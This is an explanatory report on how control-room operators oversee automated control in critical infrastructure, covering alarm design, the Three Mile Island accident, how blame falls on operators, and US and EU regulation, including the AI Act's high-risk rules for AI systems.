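# Human oversight of automated control in critical infrastructure: operator responsibility and alarm design for cascading failures

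## What do control-room operators do, and what is an alarm?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and networks that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, pipelines, water supply, refineries and nuclear plants. Automatic control runs most of it from minute to minute. Instruments measure pressures, flows, voltages and temperatures, and controllers compare the readings with the values engineers want and adjust valves, pumps and switches in response. Operators are the few people who watch over this from a control room. They adjust the process when conditions change, step in when automatic control fails, and are accountable for the result. In this report, "operator" always means the person at the desk, and "owner" means the company that owns or runs the infrastructure (for a grid, the grid company).

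When something does fail, operators act much like first responders. In *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System*, Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025) describe how operators at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, take incoming alarms, diagnose the problem, restore what they can and call in a specialist for repairs they can't make themselves. Fermilab runs a particle accelerator, and a shutdown there doesn't cut off anyone's electricity, but the division of labour would be familiar in a refinery.

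### From sensor to valve

Suppose a vessel in a refinery should stay about half full of liquid. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. If the level rises to 55%, the controller signals an actuator (a motor or an air-driven piston) to open the outlet valve a little further. Nobody in the control room has to do anything. *Control systems*, a guidance document from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the task of this kind of control loop as holding the process within its normal operating limits.

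If the outlet valve sticks, the controller keeps sending the signal to open, but the valve doesn't move and the level climbs. When the level passes a value that engineers chose beforehand, say 70%, an alarm alerts the operator with a horn and a flashing line on the screen. The controller can't correct the problem, so a person has to act. The operator might cut the flow into the vessel, open a bypass, or send a colleague outside to free the valve by hand.

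If nobody acts in time, the level reaches a safe operating limit, perhaps 90%, and protection takes over. Protection consists of automatic devices that disconnect or shut down equipment when a limit is passed, and the shutdown is called a trip. Here the trip closes the feed valve, whether or not the operator agrees. A related device, the interlock, blocks a dangerous action, such as starting the feed pump while the outlet is shut. HSE wants protection to be sufficiently independent of automatic control. If this vessel's controller, alarm and trip all relied on one level sensor, a single stuck sensor would disable all three.

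The alarm therefore sits between automatic control and automatic protection, and its main use is to give a person the chance to correct a problem before the protection has to act. According to HSE, designers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim a failure rate of one in a hundred, but no lower. On the typical figure, the operator would correct nine out of ten excursions and the trip would have to handle the tenth. These planning assumptions presume good design, so a control room in which hundreds of alarms sound at once can hardly rely on them.

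### What counts as an alarm

Control systems produce many messages, and most of them are not alarms in the strict sense. According to *Alarm Management*, a summary of the process-industry standard ISA-18.2 by the consultancy exida, the standard defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal to the operator that indicates a malfunction, deviation or other abnormal condition and requires a timely response. A limit that only writes a line to a log is therefore not an alarm, and neither is a notice meant for a maintenance technician. A "Pump stopped" message is also not an alarm if the pump is supposed to be stopped.

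The last phrase, about a timely response, is the hardest to satisfy. HSE asks that every alarm have a defined response and give the operator enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. If engineers cannot say what the operator should do when an alarm sounds, they have a reason to remove it.

A status message, such as "feed pump running", reports the state of equipment without calling for action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) advise designers to generally keep such messages off the alarm display, because the operator has to read and judge each one. HSE suggests logging events that do not merit the operator's attention. Sorting alarms from status messages can be difficult because the same signal can be either. A pump shutdown may matter a good deal while a reactor is producing power and not at all while it is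 on standby, so the Commission recommends showing the alarm only in operating modes where the shutdown is a fault.

Unlike both, a trip is a physical action. It usually produces messages too, because a protection system should indicate that it has operated. Those messages change the operator's job. The feed valve is already closed, so the operator has to check that the trip worked, keep the rest of the plant steady and find out why the level rose.

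### Five tasks, and which of them alarms serve

Research on nuclear plants divides the operator's work into five tasks. The list appears in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), a simulator study with professional operators, and it carries over to other control rooms without much strain. At the refinery vessel, the tasks would look like this:

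- Monitoring: keeping an eye on the level, the flows in and out, and the state of the valves.
- Detecting disturbances: noticing that the level is rising when it should be steady.
- Assessing the situation: working out that the outlet valve has stuck, and that the feed has not surged.
- Planning a response: choosing between cutting the feed and opening the bypass.
- Carrying it out: operating the valve, then watching whether the level falls.

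Designers build alarm systems chiefly for monitoring and detection, because a large plant has far more measurements than anyone can watch. But the operators in the simulator study also used alarms to see how one fault related to another, to check which equipment was still available for a response, and to reconstruct events afterwards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2020 guidelines reflect this wider use. They give an alarm system four functions: to alert operators to a deviation, to inform them of its nature and priority, to guide their first response, and to confirm whether that response worked. A loud horn and a flashing light are enough for detection, but they help little with diagnosis, which depends on how the alarms relate to each other and to the equipment.

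Even detection takes two steps. The 2000 study describes the operator and the alarm system together as an "alerted monitor". Software compares a reading with its limit, and the operator then decides whether the alarm is true. Each operator has their own threshold for accepting an alarm, shaped by experience. Because serious faults are rare, operators do not expect them and look for other readings that confirm the alarm before they act. This is sensible, but it takes time, and a history of false alarms makes operators more likely to discount a true one.

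### The words for a bad day

The *limit*, or setpoint, is the value at which an alarm sounds. For the vessel, it is 70%. If it were 56%, the alarm would sound at every small fluctuation and become a nuisance alarm, one that needs no action, while a limit of 89% would leave the operator only seconds to act before the trip. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks designers to weigh early warning against nuisance alarms.

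An alarm's *priority* depends on how soon the operator must act and how much is at stake. An alarm for a vessel two minutes from a trip ranks above one for a slowly clogging filter. The ranking helps only if few alarms are high priority. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, suggests roughly 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high.

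*Acknowledgement* is how an operator signals that they have seen an alarm. The operator presses a button, which stops the horn and turns the flashing light steady but does not affect the process. After an operator acknowledges a "level high" alarm, for example, the vessel can keep filling, and the light stays on until the level returns to normal.

An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The IChemE Safety Centre, drawing on industry standards, puts the usual threshold at more than ten alarms in ten minutes and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Thirty alarms between 2:00 and 2:10 are therefore a flood, and it continues if six more arrive in the next ten minutes. The Centre's target for normal running is about one alarm per ten minutes, on the reasoning that an operator needs about that long to evaluate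 a problem, correct it and see the process recover. These figures come from large process plants with central control rooms, and the Centre tells other industries to calibrate them, so they would need calibrating for a power grid.

A *consequential alarm* is an alarm triggered by the effects of an earlier fault. For example, when the trip cuts the feed to the vessel and the outlet is still stuck, the unit downstream runs short of liquid and raises its own "low flow" alarm, although nothing in that unit is broken. Equipment in a plant or a grid depends on other equipment, so one fault can produce a long series of these alarms.

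For an operator, the *root cause* is the initial fault that explains the other alarms, such as a stuck valve. Accident investigators also use the term for any underlying reason, such as a maintenance budget that left the valve unserviced for years. An operator with ten minutes to act needs to identify the stuck valve and can do nothing about the budget.

A *cascading failure* is one in which each loss overloads or disturbs other parts and makes them fail in turn. The term is used mostly for power grids. When one transmission line disconnects, its power shifts to neighbouring lines. If that overloads a neighbour, protection disconnects it too, and the power shifts again. ps-wiki's *Cascading* reproduces the definition used by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids. It describes the "uncontrolled successive loss of System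 Elements triggered by an incident at any location". The definition also requires that the losses cannot be kept from spreading beyond an area that studies have marked out in advance, so a planned, contained disconnection does not count.

Alarm floods and cascading failures often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A single stuck valve can cause a flood of alarms while all other equipment works normally. A cascade can spread through a grid while its operators receive few or no alarms, if the alarm system has failed.

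### How much the person decides

So far the operator has only had the authority to step in when automatic control falls short. Other arrangements exist, and the spread of artificial intelligence into infrastructure has prompted attempts to classify them. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish four modes of oversight and match each to infrastructure tasks.

| Mode | The person's part | Example of a task |
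|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation; safety limits and fallbacks are in place beforehand | Balancing load on a smart grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Predictive maintenance, which means servicing equipment when data suggest a coming failure |
| Human in the loop | Must approve an action before it happens | Restoring service after an outage |
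| Human in command | Sets the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Managing a large-scale failure or a cyberattack |

The most important distinction for the operator at the desk is between being *on* the loop, where an action goes ahead unless someone stops it, and being *in* the loop, where it waits for someone's approval. Sharma and Pursiainen present the four modes as ideal types, and expect a real system to switch between them or run several at once. The refinery vessel already combines modes, with a fully automated trip and a level controller that runs with a human on the loop. A restart after the trip might need the operator's approval. Engineers and managers who may never sit at the desk set the limits, so the person "in command" is often someone other than the operator.

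The scheme is a conceptual proposal based on earlier literature and technical standards. It includes no test of how well people perform in each role, which leaves much uncertain, especially about the human on the loop. The right to override is of little use to operators who learn of a problem too late or misread it, and they learn of problems largely through alarms. Sharma and Pursiainen also warn that delegating operational decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. We therefore need to ask both who is responsible when something goes wrong under mostly automatic control and whether that person can tell what is going wrong.

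## Why are operators blamed for systems they only partly control?

Operators are blamed partly because of how they get their tasks. Engineers automate whatever they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to operators. Bainbridge (1983) worked out the consequences in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants with some examples from aircraft. Most discussions of the subject still begin with this paper.

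### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge describes designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them. The designers' own errors then cause operating problems. They also leave operators the jobs they couldn't work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that weren't chosen to suit what people do well. In an automated plant, operators are left to monitor the automatic control and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

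Taking over from automatic control requires manual skill. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshot and corrected repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has watched automatic control for years may be close to a beginner when it fails. They may be unable to tell whether a swinging reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. The process is also likely to be harder to control than usual, since people seldom need to take over when it is behaving well.

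Knowledge fades in a similar way. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would have no chance to build those skills. Operators also need to know what has just changed in the process and what is about to change. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. When an alarm goes off in a process that has been running automatically, the operator has no such time to prepare and must make the first decisions with very little information.

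Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. In the refinery vessel described earlier, the controller could offset a slow blockage by gradually opening the outlet valve, and the level would look normal until the valve was fully open.

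A deeper difficulty is that operators may be unable to check the computer's decisions. If engineers installed it because it weighs more information, faster, than a person can, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer an "impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge describes monitoring as a "very boring but very responsible" job that gives operators no opportunity to acquire or keep the qualities the responsibility demands. As automatic control becomes more reliable, operators get less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training.

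Bainbridge infers all this from earlier studies, many of them on tasks much simpler than running a plant, and doesn't measure how much skill operators lose or how often the loss matters. The accident at Three Mile Island, four years before the paper, shows some of these mechanisms in a real control room, as well as how much damage misleading instruments can do.

### Two hours and eighteen minutes at Three Mile Island

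The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had been in commercial service for three months when it failed at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. They built a full-scale model of the control room from 280 photographs, and four of the operators involved walked them through the accident.

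In a reactor of this type, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where water in a second circuit boils and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure in the first circuit high enough to stop its water from boiling. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens.

The trouble began in the second circuit, when a maintenance job let water into the air lines that worked some of its valves. The valves closed, the feed pumps stopped and the turbine tripped. With less heat leaving the first circuit, its pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and after about eight seconds the reactor tripped too. Until then the protection systems had worked as designed. But when the pressure fell again, the relief valve stuck open instead of closing, and the reactor's cooling water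 began to escape. Emergency pumps had meanwhile started to feed the steam generators, but two valves that should have been open were closed and blocked the flow. A tag hid one valve's status lights. About eight minutes passed before an operator found and opened them both.

Two minutes in, the pressure had fallen low enough for the automatic protection to start emergency injection, which pumps water into the first circuit. Within about three more minutes, the operators had bypassed the protection, stopped one pump and throttled the flow from the others because the pressurizer was filling fast. Their training and the plant's technical specifications required them never to let it fill completely, since without its cushion of steam they would lose their usual control of the pressure. They had also learned to read a high level in the pressurizer as proof that the core was under water, and neither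 their instruments nor their procedures corrected that belief. But the pressure had dropped so far that the water was starting to boil, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into the pressurizer. It was nearly full while the core was running short of water, and no instrument showed the level in the core. For over an hour and a half, net injection averaged about 70 gallons a minute, while the emergency procedure specified a minimum of 250 for each injection line.

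The operators did have signs of a leak. Each came with a reason to discount it, as Malone and colleagues reconstruct their thinking:

| Sign of the stuck valve | Why it did not settle the matter |
|---|---|
| The valve's indicator light | It was off, which operators took to mean "closed". The light showed only whether the valve had an electrical signal to open, and nothing about its actual position. |
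| A hot exhaust pipe, at about 280°F against 220°F at the neighbouring safety valves | The relief valve had leaked before the accident, so they expected heat. No procedure gave a temperature that was too high. |
| Rising pressure in the tank that collected the escaping water | The gauges were outside the main operating area and kept no record of the trend. |
| Water in the reactor building's sump | They suspected a leaking steam generator. When they isolated it, the building pressure dipped slightly, which seemed to confirm the idea. |
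| Low pressure in the first circuit | The procedure for a leak described low pressure together with a *low* pressurizer level, and the level was high. |

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The control room had over 750 alarm lights, which its designers had not grouped by function or ranked by importance. A single button silenced every sound, so operators could not silence a trivial alarm without also silencing urgent ones. Malone and colleagues judged the lights to be of no real use to the operators during those 150 minutes. There was no alarm for a reactor trip or a blocked emergency feedwater system. A shift supervisor later testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

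The operators also had other problems to deal with. For most of the first hour, the shift supervisor and one operator were trying to restore the steam generators and the second circuit. At around 22 minutes, the main coolant pumps began to set off vibration alarms. Their vibration gauges were seven feet up on a back panel, about twenty feet from the pump controls. The operators had to choose between running the pumps outside their limits and stopping them, which would end the forced flow through the core. They stopped two at 74 minutes and the rest at 101.

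At 138 minutes the crew finally compared the two pipe temperatures, suspected the relief valve and closed a second valve in line with it. Pressure in the circuit immediately began to recover. According to Malone and colleagues, the people who identified the fault were new to the problem. Much of the damage was already under way. Over a third of the core melted, although Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that no deaths were directly attributed to the accident.

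### Where the blame went

Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing it primarily to human error. An Associated Press story that Elish examined opened with the claim that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one because they couldn't tell what was happening. Readers learned only at the end that the control room had made it hard to tell. When staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported some four months after the accident, *Time* ran the headline *Human error is to blame*. By then the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, was showing visitors a film whose account of the accident included equipment failures and ambiguous instruments as well as operator failures.

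President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. In its report of October 1979, the commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. It named "inappropriate operator action" as the major factor that made the incident serious. But it also listed poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and attributed these shortcomings to the owner, the equipment suppliers and the regulator. Given these shortcomings, the commission thought that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". Its "human failures" therefore included those of managers and engineers, although a reader who saw only the early pages could easily take the phrase to mean only the four people on the night shift.

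Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors did not come from deficiencies in the operators. The shift supervisor on duty had the highest requalification score of all the unit's operators, and the two control-room operators whose scores were available ranked in the upper half. Interviews gave no sign that fatigue or distraction had significantly affected them. Their training met the government's standards, but only 5% of it took place on a simulator. Two other plants from the same period had better-organised control rooms, so engineers at the time could have designed a better one.

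This verdict depends partly on how the investigators classified errors. They conceded that the operators lacked the skill and knowledge to diagnose the plant's condition, but attributed this to training. By that reasoning, almost any mistake by a competent, attentive person would be someone else's fault. A better test is whether other operators would have done the same. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there cut back emergency injection too. The plant was at low power and escaped damage. The fact that two crews at different companies made the same mistake is strong evidence that the situation produced it, though two cases can't show that every crew would have made it.

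There was also an institutional reason to blame the operators. Malone and colleagues quote a post-accident report by the regulator's staff, which observed that design errors generally require a shutdown and redesign, while human errors are usually open to "prompt and specific correction". Retraining a crew costs much less than rebuilding a control room. But Malone and colleagues objected that many supposed human errors were design faults, which retraining would not fix.

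### The moral crumple zone

Elish calls this pattern the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. This can result from how a system divides control and how journalists report accidents, without anyone intending it.

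Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At extreme angles, the computer classed its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators cited the pilots' actions, their training and the aircraft's feedback to them, while American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. One American story mentioned near the end that Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor. The crash also fits Bainbridge's argument, because the two junior pilots had flown mainly aircraft in which pilots monitor more than they fly. But Elish accepts that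 the crew had enough information and, at first, enough time to recover.

In one case Elish discusses, the press blamed the computer rather than its operators. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. When technicians entered commands quickly in a certain order, a software error made the machine deliver a dose while the screen showed that none had been given. Elish suggests that the press blamed the computer because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. On this account, a moral crumple zone is more likely soon after a well-publicised accident in which an operator visibly did something and the machine performed as designed.

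That is a useful prediction, but the evidence for it is thin. Elish picked a few famous accidents and quoted headlines about them, but did not count coverage or compare a representative set of accidents. The argument also concerns American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Three Mile Island fits the prediction only in part. The operators took the early blame, but blaming them did little to shield the technology. The accident profoundly shaped the US nuclear industry, and within a year official investigators had publicly faulted the control room, the owner and the regulator.

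Experiments, unlike headlines, can hold the facts of an accident constant. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and either could be human or machine. In some cases the secondary driver wrongly overrode a correct decision. In others the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

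The study found a bias toward blaming the human only when the human and the machine shared fault, so it matters what observers count as a machine error. A journalist in Elish's account of Three Mile Island said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't shut off the pumps. In that version, the only error is a human's wrong override, so the human gets the blame. If the stuck valve and the misleading light are included, the fault is shared, and Awad and colleagues' result suggests that people will blame the machine too little.

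In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame drivers less when the drivers have less control. Their participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash but still blamed the driver most. This is close to what Elish describes. Both experiments used written scenarios about cars, which most participants know from driving. Few people have worked in a control room, so the effect may differ in size or be absent for an accident at a refinery or in a power grid.

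### Responsible in which sense?

Much of the disagreement over Three Mile Island comes from the several meanings of "responsible". Four of them matter here:

- *Causal* responsibility means that someone's action contributed to the outcome. The operators who cut injection have it, and so do the people who caused the feedwater failure. The stuck valve was a cause too, though nobody would reproach a valve.
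- *Role* responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a job. Keeping the core cooled was the operators' duty whether or not anything went wrong.
- *Moral* responsibility means that praise or blame would be fair.
- *Legal* responsibility means that a court or regulator can impose a penalty or order compensation, on terms that vary by country and industry.

People easily move from seeing an operator as a cause of damage to blaming the operator for it. The operator's action is usually the last one before the damage, so it stands out as a cause. The operator's job also includes a duty to prevent damage, so blame seems to follow. Aviation rules make this inference even easier by naming the pilot in command as directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles.

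Philosophers since Aristotle have set two conditions for moral blame. The person must have had control over what they did, and must have known what they were doing, or at least have been in a position to know. The operators at Three Mile Island seem to have met the first condition, since nobody forced them to throttle injection and they could have left it running. Whether they met the second is debatable, because they didn't know they were uncovering the core, and ignorance excuses people only if it isn't their own fault.

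The evidence on whether the operators could have known is mixed. Someone who arrived later worked out what was happening from the same gauges, which supports the view that they could have. But the procedure described a different pattern, the one direct indicator was wrong, and the operators' training had given them a false rule about the pressurizer. The newcomer also hadn't spent two hours building a coherent but mistaken explanation. Some criticism of the crew for clinging to that explanation seems fair, but it doesn't seem fair to blame them for the melted core on that basis.

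In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) approached the problem from the design side and set two conditions for people to be really in control of a system. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to both understand what it can do and appreciate that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

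Three Mile Island does poorly on both tracking and tracing. Everyone involved wanted the core covered with water, but the combination of people, displays and pumps uncovered it, so the system as a whole was not tracking their reasons. As for tracing, the operators knew they would answer for the reactor but did not understand how it behaved once its water boiled. An engineer at the manufacturer did, and had warned colleagues in a memo more than a year before the accident that the Davis-Besse sequence could uncover the core of a reactor at full power. The warning didn't reach the operators, and their presence at the controls could not make up for what they didn't understand.

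### What operators still owe

Operators still bear some responsibility, because they accept a demanding job with real authority, and people who live near a plant are entitled to expect care from them. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. Operators also use judgement all the time. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which extends Bainbridge's idea to the whole field, engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of their usual solutions would work without it. If operators deserve credit when their improvisation saves a plant, it would be odd to say that they are never responsible for their decisions when things go wrong.

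Operators who expect the design to be blamed for every mistake may also check less carefully. The fatal Uber crash of 2018, another of Elish's cases, shows how hard it can be to divide responsibility between operator and design. The car's software misclassified a pedestrian, and automatic braking that might have prevented the crash was disabled. The test driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, had been looking down, and police said a television programme was streaming on the driver's phone. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Bainbridge's half-hour limit explains why attention would drift in such a job, but it doesn't excuse streaming a television programme while doing it.

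But the threat of blame can only prevent errors that more effort would prevent. The Three Mile Island crew were busy and, as far as investigators could tell, trying hard. Greater fear of punishment would not have shown them the position of the valve, and might have made them follow the rule about the pressurizer even more rigidly. Blame can also make people less willing to report errors. Bainbridge found that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish it, and operators have at least as much reason to keep quiet about their own near misses.

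A fairer rule would match an operator's duty to the authority, information and time they actually have. Time is the hardest limit, because no operator could fulfil a duty to respond to failures that develop within seconds. Bainbridge held that the response to such failures must be automatic, and that if reliable automation is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

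The rule distinguishes between acts at Three Mile Island that are all called "human error". The operators who throttled injection had authority and some time, but their information was wrong. Late in the accident, an operator raised the feedwater flow to a steam generator that was already isolated while the other generator boiled dry. Malone and colleagues think the operator probably reached for the wrong control on a panel whose A and B valves followed no consistent order. By contrast, whoever left the feedwater valves closed before the accident was not working in a crisis. Elish traces the closure to a routine test two days earlier. Malone and colleagues could not establish the reason, but they thought that if any error was the operators' own, it was this one. Managers had known for weeks about the recurring blockages in the pipework where the accident began. They had the authority to shut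 the reactor down for repairs but chose to keep it running.

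## What do law and regulation ask of operators, owners and developers?

Most law on control rooms puts duties on companies. It gives the person at the desk authority, and in nuclear plants a personal licence, but the owner is usually the one breaking the rules when a shift is exhausted or false alarms go uncorrected. Legal terms can obscure this. In US pipeline regulations, "operator" means the company and "controller" means the person at the desk, so a clause requiring "each operator" to manage alarms applies to the owner. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 calls a developer a "provider" and an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer".

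### Pipelines: authority, sleep and alarms in one rule

The American pipeline rules are among the broadest control-room laws. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration adopted them in 2009 as two nearly identical regulations, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 49 CFR 195.446 for oil and other hazardous liquids.

The owner must write down what an operator may decide in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and who else may direct or overrule the operator's technical actions. If a supervisor restarts a line that an operator shut down because of a suspected leak, the written procedures should show whether the supervisor had the authority.

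Shifts must leave operators enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and the owner must decide the maximum number of hours they may work. Training must cover abnormal conditions that are likely to occur together or in sequence, and operators must practise recognising them on a simulator or in a tabletop exercise.

The alarm provisions require a written plan with recurring checks:

- Every month, the owner identifies safety-related points that have produced false alarms, and those where someone has inhibited the alarm, stopped the scanning or fixed the reading by hand for longer than the work required.
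- Every year, it verifies the limits and descriptions of safety-related alarms.
- Every year, it examines how much activity reaches each operator, to make sure there is enough time to analyse alarms and react to them.

The workload check requires owners to manage the demands on operators' attention. But the rule sets no limit on the number of alarms, so owners who want a figure have to take one from voluntary standards, and an inspector who thinks a control room is overloaded has no legal limit to cite.

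Owners must also compare control-room displays with the equipment in the field whenever they add or move equipment that affects safety. This check catches crossed wires and mislabelled valves. It might not have caught the misleading light at Three Mile Island, because the light would have matched the valve's position unless someone tested it with the valve stuck.

After a reportable accident, the owner has to review whether control-room actions contributed and, if so, correct any deficiencies in areas such as fatigue, procedures and the set-up of the control system. This makes it harder to end an investigation at the operator's last action. However, the gas rule has a large gap, because its alarm provisions don't apply to control rooms that only run distribution networks with fewer than 250,000 customer connections, or transmission lines without a compressor station. These control rooms still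 have to follow the fatigue and record-keeping provisions.

### Grids: the power to act

Grid operators sometimes have to cut off customers to save the rest of the network, so the American standards emphasize the authority to act. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission makes them binding in the United States. Under standard TOP-001, a company that runs transmission lines must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others. Power plants and local distributors must follow those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. An earlier standard, PER-001, expressly required companies to give their operators the authority to act. The current wording puts the duty on the company, which acts through its operators.

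Standard PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time desks with operators certified by examination. Standard TOP-010 requires a separate monitor that notifies operators if the alarm software stops working, which addresses a problem Bainbridge raised about who notices when the alarm system itself fails.

Unlike the pipeline rules, the grid standards do not cover operators' sleep or the alarm workload of each operator. A grid company can therefore comply by having certified operators with full authority and a working alarm system, even if that system sends the operators far more alarms than they can read.

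### Nuclear plants: a test before approval

Nuclear law covers the design of the control room as well as the people who work there. Rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted after Three Mile Island require applicants to submit a control-room design that reflects the state of the art in human factors before they commit to building the panels. The Commission's staff review the design using the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. They first examine how the applicant studied past operating problems and divided tasks between people and automatic control, then staffing, displays, procedures and training. The alarm guidelines described earlier give detailed criteria for the displays.

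The last major step is integrated system validation. Crews handle normal events and accidents on a simulator of the finished control room, and the applicant compares their performance with criteria set in advance. A design that meets every guideline on colours and labels can still fail if the crew diagnoses a leak too late.

Nuclear operators, unlike pipeline operators, are also personally accountable, because the Commission licenses each of them and can suspend or revoke the licence. The law also gives them unusual discretion. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public, no action within the conditions would do so, and a senior licensed operator approves. A rule like this would address one problem at Three Mile Island, where technical specifications discouraged the crew from letting the pressurizer fill. It would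 not have addressed another, which was that the crew didn't know the core was short of water. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the Commission to revise its regulations as a whole, so these details may change.

### Which AI systems the European Union regulates

The rules described so far apply whatever software a control room uses. The EU's AI Act adds duties for particular AI systems, and the strictest apply to those it classes as "high-risk". Annex III, point 2, puts an AI system in this class if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, running critical digital networks, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water.

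Much depends on the definition of a safety component, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret narrowly. To qualify, a system must itself directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by triggering a safe stop. The guidelines exclude systems that only inform, support or optimise, software used only for cybersecurity, and any system whose user isn't an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical.

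These conditions exclude much of the infrastructure that the alarm research comes from. The gas category leaves out oil pipelines and refineries, so point 2 would not cover an AI system that protected the refinery vessel described earlier. Point 2 also does not cover safety components in nuclear energy production, which other European law governs, although it can cover the electrical parts of a nuclear plant. Some excluded systems could still be high-risk as components of products that EU safety law already regulates.

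For electricity, the European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| AI system | High-risk? | Reason given in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It concerns critical functions. |
| Warns the control centre of a coming outage, so that an operator can switch loads | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage. |
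| Detects anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only enriches the operator's decision. |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid, where errors can affect stability | No | It has no direct link to the potential harm. |

Engineers would probably struggle to apply this consistently. The first and third systems may be the same software, described differently. A program that sorts through 300 alarms and identifies the likely root cause could count as high-risk because it supports decisions about stability or shutdown, or as not high-risk because it leaves every decision to the operator. The reasoning about false warnings also covers only one kind of error. A program that misses a coming outage, or identifies the wrong line as the cause, can leave an operator worse off than having no program. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light that only provided information misled operators for more than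 two hours.

The legislation itself may be broader than the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which date from May 2026. The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, the day before the Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act's definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience, but includes any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Under that test, the developer of a diagnostic aid would have to consider what happens when operators believe a wrong answer.

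### What developers must build and owners must provide

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Developers can build them into the system or specify them for the user to put in place.

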